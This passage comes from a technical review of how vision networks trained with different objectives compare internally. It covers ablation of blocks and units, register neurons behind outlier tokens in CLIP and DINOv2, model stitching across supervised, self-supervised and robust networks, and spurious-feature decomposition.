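Their self-supervised networks also differ in how much accuracy they lose when blocks are removed. DINOv2-Giant kept 98.4% of its original ImageNet accuracy without 10 of its 40 blocks. In a separate test, Viespoli and Nanni fitted new classifiers for 12 other image datasets. Removing 8 of DINOv2's 40 blocks left its average accuracy at 82.0%, the same as before. Removing 4 of the 24 blocks in DINOv3, its successor, lowered the average from 84.9% to 77.2%. The share of blocks removed was similar, so the difference is evidence against a general rule that self-supervision makes layers dispensable. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that DINOv3 has little redundancy because it learned to imitate a much larger network. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 also differ in depth, width and data,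 and Viespoli and Nanni tested only one network trained by imitation.

### Removing single units

The same questions arise for units, but a comparison across objectives can't use their positions. Researchers first have to choose units by some property and then test whether the network depends on them. A common choice is class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, defined it as

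$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5, and one that responds to a single class has an index of 1.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tested how much standard ResNet-50s depend on class-selective channels, which seem to detect something the network has to name. They trained the networks on ImageNet from ten different seeds, then set channels to zero one after another, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the network's early and middle stages, removing selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, but in the last stage it did more.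 Selectivity in the earlier stages was highest during the first few passes through the training data and then declined. Suppressing it from the start of training made the final network less accurate, while suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards had little effect.

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity index. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy, so networks that perform almost equally well can differ greatly in how their single units respond. They also checked that the network hadn't spread the same selectivity over combinations of units. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in all the networks they tried.

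Removing units chosen by what they respond to can still have a large and specific effect. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) showed this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, using a self-supervised AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They used test pictures to find units that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then set each group to zero throughout the network and measured how often the right category was among the five highest scores. Removing the face units lowered this accuracy by 53.2 percentage points on the ten worst-affected ImageNet categories, which included several dog breeds and "seat belt", whose photographs often contain people. Removing the scene units left the same categories mostly unaffected, and removing random groups of the same size didn't produce such specific losses.

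These results are compatible with those of Ranadive and colleagues, who measured overall accuracy. If accuracy falls by 53 points in each of ten categories out of 1,000 and doesn't change in the others, overall accuracy falls by only about half a point. Prince and colleagues also removed whole groups of similar units at once, which leaves fewer substitutes than removing one unit does.

They also found face, body, scene and word units in an AlexNet trained on labels, but they report the effects of removing them only for the self-supervised network. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found face and scene units in the last stage of eight self-supervised ResNet-50s, where they make up about 3.6% and 3.2% of the units. They selected these units by their responses, so the finding doesn't show that the networks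 depend on them equally. Removing the groups from standard, robust and self-supervised ResNet-50s, with several seeds for each, would show whether recognition of the same categories gets worse in all of them.

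## The neurons behind outlier tokens in CLIP and DINOv2

The units discussed so far mostly respond to something in the picture. Vision transformers also contain neurons that make the vectors of a few tokens extremely long. Researchers found such neurons in CLIP, which is trained with captions, and in DINOv2, which is trained on images alone, then carried out the same intervention in both.

### Attention maps and outlier tokens

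An attention map shows how much weight attention heads give each patch when they update the class token. Caron and colleagues found that the maps in DINO's last layer follow the objects in a photograph. Maps from transformers trained on labels follow them much less clearly. The LOST algorithm uses DINO's features to locate objects without human annotation.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that LOST worked poorly with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 did well on other tasks that depend on local detail. DINOv2's attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the background. The tokens at these spots had about ten times the norm (vector length) of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These outlier tokens tended to occur at patches that looked like their neighbours, such as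 parts of a plain background.

Darcet and colleagues fitted linear models to single tokens to find out what information outlier tokens contain. The models predicted an ordinary token's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time, and an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. But outliers were better for identifying the subject of the whole image. On photographs of aircraft, classifiers were 17.1% accurate when given one ordinary token, 79.1% when given an outlier, and 87.3% when given the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

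They remedied this by training the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, which receive no part of the image and are discarded at the end. The large norms then occurred only in the registers. On one collection of photographs, LOST's rate of correct localisation rose from 35.3% to 55.4% with DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% with DeiT-III, a transformer trained on labels. With OpenCLIP it fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which very large activations appear in patches that vary from image to image in CLIP and DINOv2, but always in the same register in a DINOv2 model with registers.

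### Objective or scale

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and added smaller models. Together, the two sets of results cover three kinds of training.

| Network | Training | Sizes without outliers | Sizes with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | images only | Small, Base | none found |
| DINOv2 | images only | Tiny, Small, Base | Large, Huge, giant |
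| DeiT-III | labels | none found | Small to Huge |
| OpenCLIP | captions | none found | Base to giant |

The DINOv2 row shows that model size matters when the method stays the same. Training length matters too, since outliers appeared in the giant model only after a third of its training. But size can't explain everything, because at Base size the two self-supervised networks have no outliers and the other two do. Baxevanakis and colleagues also found at least as many outliers in OpenCLIP's Base model as in its Huge one.

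DINO's clean attention maps are weak evidence that its objective prevents outliers, because Darcet and colleagues compared a Base DINO with a giant DINOv2, and a Base DINOv2 also has clean maps. DINOv2's training also used more images and an additional loss for predicting the content of hidden patches. Darcet and colleagues say they couldn't determine which aspects of training produce outliers, though the type and length of training and the size of the model all seem to contribute.

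The models' training sets also differ, which complicates the comparison. However, Darcet and colleagues trained a Base DeiT-III and a Large DINOv2 on the same collection, ImageNet-22k, and both developed outliers. So neither labels nor self-supervision prevents outliers on those images, but because the models differ in size, we can't tell whether one objective produces them sooner. Researchers could train Base and Large transformers with each objective on the same images, for equally long and from several seeds, and record when outliers first appear. If networks trained on labels or captions developed them at Base size and self-supervised networks only at Large size, the objective would be changing the size at which outliers appear. Training a larger DINO for longer would show whether DINO is really an exception.

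The layer at which researchers measure the norms also matters. In the Large DINOv2, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw a bright spot in the attention map without a large norm in the last layer, and concluded that attention artifacts and outlier tokens are different things. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the largest norms in this model drop at the last layer, and looked for outliers one layer earlier. The bright spot may therefore belong to a token that was an outlier until the last layer. Checking earlier layers would also show whether the networks that seem free of outliers have them before the last layer.

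Outliers continue to appear in newer networks. *DINOv3* (2025) reports them in DINOv2's successor. A change to the attention mechanism removed only some of them, so the developers used registers throughout. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports them in CLIP training on industrial-scale data, where adding registers improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.3%.

### Finding the neurons and moving their activations

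Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to individual neurons. They measured the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP step for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In both CLIP and DINOv2, this norm jumped after one MLP, and the class token began attending strongly to the outliers soon afterwards. Only a few of that MLP's neurons were consistently very active at the outliers.

To find such neurons automatically, they marked the set $O_i$ of outlier tokens in each image $i$, using a cutoff for the norm. They then scored each neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ by its average activation at those tokens over $M$ images:

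$$s_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p \in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(i,p).$$

The neurons with the highest scores are the "register neurons". The settings were as follows, with layers counted from zero.

| | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | captions | images only |
| Number of layers | 12 | 24 |
| Layer whose MLP produces the outliers | 6 | 17 |
| Norm cutoff | 75 | 150 |
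| Layers searched | 0 to 5 | 0 to 17 |
| Register neurons selected | 10 | 45 |

The selected neurons make up about 0.05% of those searched in OpenCLIP and 0.06% in DINOv2. In OpenCLIP they all come before the layer where the outliers appear, and changing them also changes the active neurons in that layer. In DINOv2 they are in the second half of the network.

The intervention does not change the weights. For each register neuron, it copies the highest activation across all tokens to a chosen token and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. For example, if a neuron has activations of 0, 9, 0 and 7 at four patches, all four become 0 and the chosen token gets 9. In both networks, the chosen token then became the outlier and attracted the class token's attention. Jiang and colleagues could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart.

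They ran two controls in OpenCLIP. Moving the activations of equally many random neurons from the same layers didn't move the outliers. Giving random neurons the register neurons' high activations didn't move them either, so a large activation alone isn't enough. The effect seems to depend on the direction in which a neuron changes the token. The register neurons they examined, unlike random neurons, had unusually large output weights in the same few coordinates of the token vector.

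### Effects in the two networks

Jiang and colleagues also moved the activations to a token outside the image, which they added as a vector of zeros. The large norms then appeared on this "test-time register" instead, and the bright spots disappeared from the attention maps of both networks. The researchers then compared task scores, including those of a DINOv2 model trained with registers, but no OpenCLIP model trained with registers was available.

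| Task | OpenCLIP | With test-time register | DINOv2 | With test-time register | Trained with registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 77.4% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| Labelling every pixel (overlap) | 40.2 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Estimating depth (error) | 0.603 | 0.595 | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| Outlining objects from attention maps (overlap) | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
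| Locating objects with LOST | 30.8% | 30.9% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |

The intervention had the same internal effect in both networks but helped them with different tasks, and it harmed neither on these measures. DINOv2 gained 21.6 points with LOST and very little in outlining objects, while OpenCLIP gained 5.3 points in outlining and almost nothing with LOST. Trained registers didn't help OpenCLIP with LOST either. This is probably because, as Darcet and colleagues had found, LOST works best for OpenCLIP with the "value" vectors that attention heads pass on, and the outliers barely show up in those.

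Jiang and colleagues also used outliers to make OpenAI's CLIP less likely to be misled by words written on objects. A token loses its local information when it becomes an outlier, so they moved outliers onto the misleading words. This reduced the share of photographs in which the words changed the classification from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the text with its average colour worked about as well (7.6%). Moving the outliers leaves CLIP able to read elsewhere in the image, unlike switching off its text-reading heads, but it needs a separate program to find the text first.

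### Why the network needs somewhere to put them

When Jiang and colleagues removed OpenCLIP's outliers by setting its register neurons to zero, without moving their activations elsewhere, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Outliers do contain information about the image, since a linear classifier given only DINOv2's test-time register reaches 84.5% on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image. The drop in OpenCLIP's accuracy might suggest that the network needs this information.

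Another experiment suggests a different reason for the loss. Jiang and colleagues kept OpenCLIP's register neurons at zero and gave each attention head a constant key and value, averaged from the test-time register over 1,000 images. In attention, a token's key determines how much weight it gets, and its value is what it contributes. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although the constants carried no information about the current image. For this task, then, the network seems to need a stable target for its attention more than the outliers' content. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) describes one proposed explanation for outliers. The softmax in attention makes the weights add up to one, so a head that needs nothing from the other tokens still has to put its weight somewhere.

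The same distinction matters for trained registers. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) compares zeroing registers with replacing them by their average, matched noise or registers from other images. It argues that zeroing makes DINO-type networks look more dependent on the registers' content than they are. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no consistent gain from giving a linear classifier the registers in addition to the class token and the average patch.

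### A background bias that registers don't remove

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) dispute that large norms are the root cause of the problem. They computed the cosine similarity between each patch token and the class token, then counted how often the most similar patch lay within the box around the object.

| Training | ResNet | Transformer | Transformer with trained registers |
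|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| Images only (DINO) | 71.1% | 45.3% | not reported |

Registers removed the large norms but didn't improve this score, and DINO's transformer scores poorly even though it has no large norms. Shi and colleagues attribute the bias to "lazy aggregation". A target for the whole image doesn't specify where the object is, and global attention lets information about the object spread to the many background patches. When they restricted attention in a small transformer to nearby patches, the score rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

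Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so there was no strong reason to expect that removing large norms would improve this score. The result still shows that removing them doesn't guarantee that a patch token describes its own patch. Shi and colleagues changed how the network forms its class token during training. This raised DINO's score to 69.7% and removed the large norms in a network trained on labels, which suggests that the norms are one consequence of a broader problem. That is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding, because the register neurons can produce the norms even if something else in training makes them useful.

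### What transferred

The same search found a small group of register neurons in both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, and the same operation on those neurons moved the outlier tokens. In both models, a few MLP neurons increased the norms of certain tokens, which then attracted attention. The relevant layer, the number of neurons and the norm cutoff differed between the models, so a list of OpenCLIP's ten register neurons would be of no use for editing DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues didn't match individual neurons between the two networks, so their experiments don't show whether any of them correspond.

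CLIP and DINOv2 differ in size and training data as well as objective, which makes a similarity between them more impressive, though it would make a difference hard to explain. The evidence doesn't yet cover all the objectives, because Jiang and colleagues didn't look for these neurons in a transformer trained on labels. DeiT-III, which was trained on labels, does have outlier tokens at every size tested.

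The procedure sometimes needs a second search for neurons. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to SigLIP 2, another family of encoders trained with captions, and used the encoders' outputs to train image generators. With the Base encoder, a test-time register improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, from 5.89 to 4.63. A larger encoder, So400, had two groups of outliers. Treating the neurons found in the first search removed only the more prominent group, so Wu and colleagues searched again and treated both sets of neurons together. The distance fell from 7.04 to 6.66 with the first set treated, and to 6.48 with both.

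Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, object that the original search relies on settings chosen by hand for each architecture. They choose the layers automatically, by comparing how strongly each part of the network amplifies real activations and random vectors of the same length. If $W$ is the part's weight matrix, $z$ its usual input and $\tilde z$ the random vector, the score is

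$$\frac{\|Wz\|}{\|W\tilde z\|}.$$

A score near 1 means the part treats real activations like noise. The search covers the layers with the highest scores. Hong and colleagues used this method on both OpenCLIP and DINOv2, but still set the number of neurons by hand, at 32 or 64 per layer.

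## Joining the first part of one network to the rest of another

Jiang and colleagues had to search for register neurons separately in each network because they had no way to translate OpenCLIP's units into DINOv2's. Model stitching, the transplant between networks mentioned in the first section, learns such a translation and tests whether the second network can use what the first computed.

### How stitching works

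Let A be the network that supplies the early layers (the front network) and B the one that supplies the later layers (the end network). The experiment has five steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network, usually at the same position, and freeze all the weights of both.
2. Run a training image through A up to the chosen layer.
3. Convert the activations into B's coordinates with a small map $T$.
4. Run the rest of B on the result and compute the loss.
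5. Adjust only $T$ to lower the loss over many images, then measure accuracy on test images.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, summarise the result as a stitching penalty. If $A_{\le \ell}$ is A's computation up to layer $\ell$ and $B_{>\ell}$ is B's computation after it, the penalty is

$$\min_T \ \mathrm{err}\big(B_{>\ell} \circ T \circ A_{\le \ell}\big) - \mathrm{err}(B),$$

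where err is the share of test images that a network misclassifies. A penalty near zero means that B works about as well with A's early layers as with its own.

In a convolutional network, $T$ is usually a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear mixture of channels at every position. Suppose A represents edges in channel 1 and red in channel 2, while B has red in channel 1, at twice the strength, and edges in channel 2. The right map is then

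$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without a map, B would treat A's edges as red, so stitching would fail even for two networks that differ only in the order of their units. But a very powerful map could learn the task itself and succeed with almost any front network. A 1×1 convolution between two layers of 64 channels has only 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 parameters, and it can't combine information from neighbouring positions. To check that their maps were simple enough, Bansal and colleagues used a randomly initialised, untrained network as the front. The penalty was high, especially when the join was in a late layer. Retraining all of B's later layers instead of a small map could hide the difference between a trained front network and a random one.

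### Self-supervised and supervised networks

Bansal and colleagues first stitched pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. Across several architectures, including a vision transformer, the penalty was at most 3 percentage points. The penalty stayed within the same limit when they stitched a SimCLR ResNet-18 to a supervised one trained on the same data, so by this measure, changing the objective did no more harm than changing the seed.

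On ImageNet, they joined the first layers of self-supervised ResNet-50s, including SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, to the remaining layers of a supervised ResNet-50. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points, whichever layer they joined the networks at. Some loss is unsurprising, because SimCLR's accuracy was only 68.8%, compared with about 75% for the other networks. When nearly all the layers come from SimCLR, the stitched network is unlikely to do much better than SimCLR.

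These results seem to conflict with those of Grigg and colleagues, who used CKA and found that SimCLR and supervised networks diverge in their last stage. Bansal and colleagues also found low CKA at some layers of two CIFAR-10 networks that they could stitch with little loss, with values ranging from 0.35 to 0.9. The measures can disagree because CKA compares everything in a layer, whereas a map can ignore what B doesn't need. Adding 1,000 channels of random noise to a layer would lower its CKA with other layers, but a map could give those channels zero weight.

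The labels also had little effect on the early layers. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects, then stitched its first half to the second half of a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. This first half worked as well as the ten-class network's own. The same was true of networks trained with 10% or 50% random labels, but not of one trained entirely on random labels. Bansal and colleagues conclude that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

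### Robust and standard networks

Robust and standard networks are a harder test because adversarial training makes a network ignore patterns that standard networks rely on. In *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, Balogh and Jelasity (2023) stitched CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s after each of their eight blocks. Their two main robust networks classified 84.6% and 80.2% of unaltered images correctly, and 56.7% and 52.1% under an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The two standard networks classified 90.7% and 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 0% under attack.

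They first trained the maps on unaltered images. Whichever networks they combined, the stitched network's accuracy on unaltered images was between that of the two originals, or above both when both were robust. Robustness was much harder to preserve. When the front came from a standard network, robustness disappeared if that front included more than the first few layers. When the front came from a robust network and the end from a standard one, the stitched network stayed robust only if the join was in the last layers.

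This loss of robustness doesn't prove that the features are incompatible. Two robust networks joined to each other also lost their robustness when the join was in the first half. Even a robust network joined to itself became less robust and more accurate on unaltered images, although the features on both sides were identical. Training a few thousand weights on unaltered images can evidently undo much of the effect of adversarial training.

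Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained the maps adversarially too, with a loss that weights attacked images by $\alpha$ and unaltered ones by $1-\alpha$. The results for $\alpha = 0.5$ were as follows.

| Front | End | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | preserved at all layers | preserved at all layers |
| Standard | Standard | preserved only in later layers | near zero |
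| Standard | Robust | preserved | partly preserved in the first few layers, then lost |
| Robust | Standard | reduced in the first half, preserved in the last layers | preserved only in the last layers |

With $\alpha = 1$, some of the stitched networks assigned most images to a single class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that always predicts the same class is right 10% of the time, with or without an attack. An accuracy of 10% under attack is therefore not evidence of a match.

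The last layers of different networks seem to be interchangeable mainly because earlier layers have already separated the classes, rather than because the networks share features. Balogh and Jelasity stitched the first part of a CIFAR-10 network to the last few layers of a network trained on photographs of house numbers, and the combined network still classified CIFAR-10 images well. The house-number network is unlikely to have features for frogs or trucks. But the first part has already grouped the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters, so the map between the two parts only has to assign each cluster to one of the ten digits. A successful join near the output is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent images in the same way.

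Balogh and Jelasity also took a network with six robust blocks followed by two standard ones and applied feature inversion, the test that Engstrom and colleagues used on robust networks. They still recovered recognisable images, so the last two blocks don't need adversarial training for this to work. They found similar patterns with other architectures, including ResNet-50, and on other small-image datasets. They conclude that robust and standard networks are functionally similar for accuracy on unaltered images, but generally not for accuracy under attack.

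### Reaching the right labels by another route

A successful join shows that the map and B's later layers can get the right labels from A's activations, but not that the map has reproduced the activations B normally uses. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the front's layer was much deeper than the layer it replaced. They suggest that the maps produce different activations that happen to lead to similar results.

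This can happen because training adjusts the map only to predict the labels, a method called task-loss matching. The alternative, direct matching, adjusts it to reproduce B's own activations:

$$\min_T \ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,T\big(A_{\le \ell}(x)\big) - B_{\le \ell}(x)\,\big\|.$$

Suppose B's layer has one unit for the length of a dog's snout and another for the length of its ears. Both are 0 in photographs of cars. In photographs of dogs, each is equally likely to be 1 or 3, independently of the other. B adds the two values, and a higher total makes "dog" more likely. A has a single unit, which is 1 if there is grass in the photograph and 0 if there isn't. In this dataset, all the dogs and none of the cars are on grass.

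Task-loss matching could map grass to the activations (10, 0), which gives every dog a high score even though B never produces a snout value of 10 by itself. Direct matching maps grass to the averages, (2, 2), which also separates the dogs from the cars but leaves an average squared error of 1 in each unit for the dogs. Accuracy alone would suggest that A has B's features, but the remaining error shows that A has no information about snouts or ears.

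*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compares the two methods on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different seed. By a good measure of similarity, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer in the same network. In another network of the same architecture, the most similar layer should be the one at the same position. The percentages below show how often the right layer was the most similar one by each measure.

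| Measure | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, remaining error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

Random guessing would match layers correctly 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the transformers, which have twelve. With task-loss matching, a different layer often scored higher as a substitute for a given layer than that layer itself did. Direct matching avoided this error, but none of the measures matched layers well between two transformers.

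Balogh and Jelasity then trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those the layer normally produces. With task-loss matching, the detectors could usually distinguish the stitched activations from ordinary ones, often almost perfectly. This sometimes happened even when the researchers stitched a layer to itself and the map started as the identity. With direct matching, stitched networks that were accurate also had normal activations.

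This objection applies less to failed joins, because task-loss matching can use any route to the right labels. If a join still fails, A probably lacks something that B's later layers need, unless the training of the map went wrong. So the finding that a robust end network can't recover robustness from the middle or late layers of a standard one still holds. The successful joins between self-supervised and supervised networks support a weaker conclusion than Bansal and colleagues drew. They show that the self-supervised encoders contain information that a supervised network's later layers can use and that a random front network doesn't provide, but they don't establish that the two kinds of network have the same features.

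Direct matching dates back to at least 2021, when *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* compared it with trained stitching. Later experiments on self-supervised and robust networks showed that direct matching, too, fails to detect some things.

### Images that the front network treats as the same

Direct matching on photographs can't detect whether two networks ignore different things, as the metamers of Feather and colleagues suggest they often do. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) therefore trained the map on metamers. For each training image $x$, they made a metamer $x'$ for the front network's chosen layer. One version of their method then trains the stitched network to give the same output for $x'$ as B does:

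$$\min_T \ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(B_{>\ell}(T(A_{\le \ell}(x'))),\ B(x')\big).$$

Other versions match B's activations at the join, and some also match them in later layers. All of them use ordinary images for the final test.

In the artificial example from the section on self-supervision, A's unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and B's computes $x_1 - x_2$. Since $x_2$ is zero in photographs, the best map for photographs alone leaves A's value unchanged. A's unit outputs 3 for both the photograph and its metamer, but B's outputs −1 for the metamer. A map trained on this metamer turns 3 into −1, so on the original photograph the stitched network gets −1 where B would have 3.

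To compare the stitched network with B, Athanasiadis and colleagues used the agreement between their probabilities for each image. If $g$ and $h$ are the two lists of probabilities, the agreement is

$$\frac{g \cdot h}{\max(g \cdot g,\ h \cdot h)}.$$

For $g = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $h = (0.5, 0.5)$, it is 0.5/0.68, or about 74%.

In their first experiment, the end network was always the same CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. They stitched four kinds of front network to it:

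- the end network itself
- a network trained in the same way from a different seed
- a SimCLR network with a classifier fitted on top
- a network trained on images with an added pixel whose colour revealed the class.

On ordinary images, the fourth network was barely better than guessing. Yet ordinary stitching found high similarity in the deep layers of all four networks, whether it used direct matching or task-loss matching. In a related experiment, the maps learned to use such pixels, although neither network had encountered them.

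When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained the maps on metamers, agreement fell more steeply with each successive kind of front network, and for the fourth it soon reached chance. SimCLR therefore differed from the supervised network more than a second seed did, which the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues did not show. The objective may not fully explain this difference, because SimCLR's training included additional colour changes.

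Athanasiadis and colleagues then tested every combination of robust and standard networks, using two ResNet-18s of each kind. Half of the robust networks' training loss came from images whose pixel values had been changed by up to 8/255. The researchers stitched the networks together at nine places, trained and tested separate maps for unaltered and attacked images, and repeated each combination with three front networks.

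With ordinary direct matching, all the combinations looked compatible on both kinds of image. So on unaltered images, the compatibility that Balogh and Jelasity found doesn't depend on task-loss matching. The result is also consistent with the earlier loss of robustness, because agreeing with B is different from classifying images correctly under attack. Maps trained on metamers showed clear differences between robust and standard networks, and agreement was consistently highest when both networks were robust. The same ranking held for VGG-16, a small vision transformer and networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes.

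Low agreement between a robust and a standard network is hard to attribute to the objective, because in this comparison two standard networks with different seeds agreed less than two robust ones did. Part of the difference could therefore come from the peculiarities of each standard network. The method is also less reliable on larger images. In one check, a larger vision transformer was stitched to itself, and training to match B's output failed to recover even the identity map.

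Ordinary stitching therefore tests whether B can use A's activations for photographs, while stitching trained on metamers also penalises differences that may never appear with photographs.

### Whether robustness makes networks more alike

The high agreement between robust networks fits an earlier claim that adversarial training leads even different architectures to similar representations. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, tested this with networks trained on ImageNet. They were concerned that features that occur together make networks look more similar than they are. For example, Jones (2022) explains in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* that if one network detects eyes and another detects ears, photographs of animals will activate both, and CKA will be high even though the networks use different features.

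To fix this, they separated such features with feature inversion, starting from an image of a different class from the target photograph. The new image should contain the features that the network being inverted uses and few of the others. In the example, an image made for the eye network might have eyes but no ears, so the ear network would no longer respond. They then computed CKA between the two networks on these images.

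Jones and colleagues found that architectures were much less similar than earlier comparisons had suggested, but that similarity increased with adversarial robustness. They also found an asymmetric overlap between the representations of robust and standard networks. They concluded that robust training strongly limits which functions a network can learn and leads different architectures towards a common set of representations.

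In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the test with four similarity measures and three datasets. Their $\ell_2$ budgets ranged from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and a 100-class subset of it, and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. They always compared networks with the same budget.

| What they compared | ImageNet | 100-class subset and CIFAR-10 |
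|---|---|---|
| Representations of inverted images | more similar with robustness | more similar with robustness |
| Representations of ordinary images | more similar with robustness | no clear trend, except in which images are nearest neighbours |

The four measures agreed on ImageNet, so the original result doesn't depend on CKA. But the trend didn't appear for ordinary images in the other datasets, so the convergence is less general than Jones and colleagues proposed. Robust networks may also retain less information about an image, which would leave them fewer ways to differ.

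As the attack budget grew, robust networks gave the same answer to ordinary images less often, even though their representations were similar and their answers to inverted images became more alike. Some of this decline in agreement is unsurprising, because less accurate networks have more opportunities to make different mistakes. Error consistency, the measure Geirhos and colleagues used, would help separate the decline from the change in accuracy.

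Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final linear layer. They removed this layer from ImageNet networks with a budget of 3 and trained a new one on each network's frozen representation. The new classifiers were less accurate and less robust than the originals, but they agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers did in either robust or standard networks. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new classifier performed poorly. Retraining the final layers of standard networks in the same way would show whether the increase in agreement depends on robust representations or would occur in any set of networks given similarly trained classifiers.

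## Removing a spurious feature found in a robust network from other classifiers

Removing an unwanted feature from a network requires only the direction that represents it, whereas stitching translates a whole layer. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched a robust ResNet-50 for such features and then reduced their influence in dozens of other ImageNet classifiers, some trained with other objectives.

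### Bird feeders, graffiti and water jets

A spurious feature is something a classifier uses as evidence for a class although it isn't part of the object. Many ImageNet photographs of hummingbirds include a bird feeder, so a network can learn to associate feeders with hummingbirds. People use context too, so relying on it isn't always a mistake. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

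Classifiers can label graffiti alone as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves alone as "koala". An ordinary test set hardly reveals these errors, because it contains few pictures of graffiti without a train. Other errors occur when two classes share a feature. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. The bird feeder causes both kinds of error, because classifiers answer "hummingbird" for a feeder alone and for bees on a feeder.

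### Splitting a class score into components

The method starts from the numbers $\phi(x)$ that enter the final linear layer. For a class $k$ with weights $w_k$ and bias $b_k$, multiply each number by its weight:

$$\psi_k(x) = w_k \odot \phi(x).$$

The entries of $\psi_k(x)$ add up to the class score, apart from the bias. Neuhaus and colleagues computed this vector for every training image of class $k$ and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ ordered by how much the vectors vary along them. If $\bar\psi_k$ is the average vector for the class and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, component $l$ contributes

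$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1} \cdot v_l)\,\big((\psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k) \cdot v_l\big)$$

to the score, which is the sum of all these contributions and a constant:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \mathbf{1} \cdot \bar\psi_k + b_k.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons, no bias, an average vector of (3, 1), and components $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $v_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. An image with $\psi = (5, 2)$ has a score of 7. Its difference from the average is (2, 1), which is $2v_1 + v_2$. The first component contributes $1.4 \times 2 = 2.8$, the second contributes $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, and the constant contributes the remaining 4.

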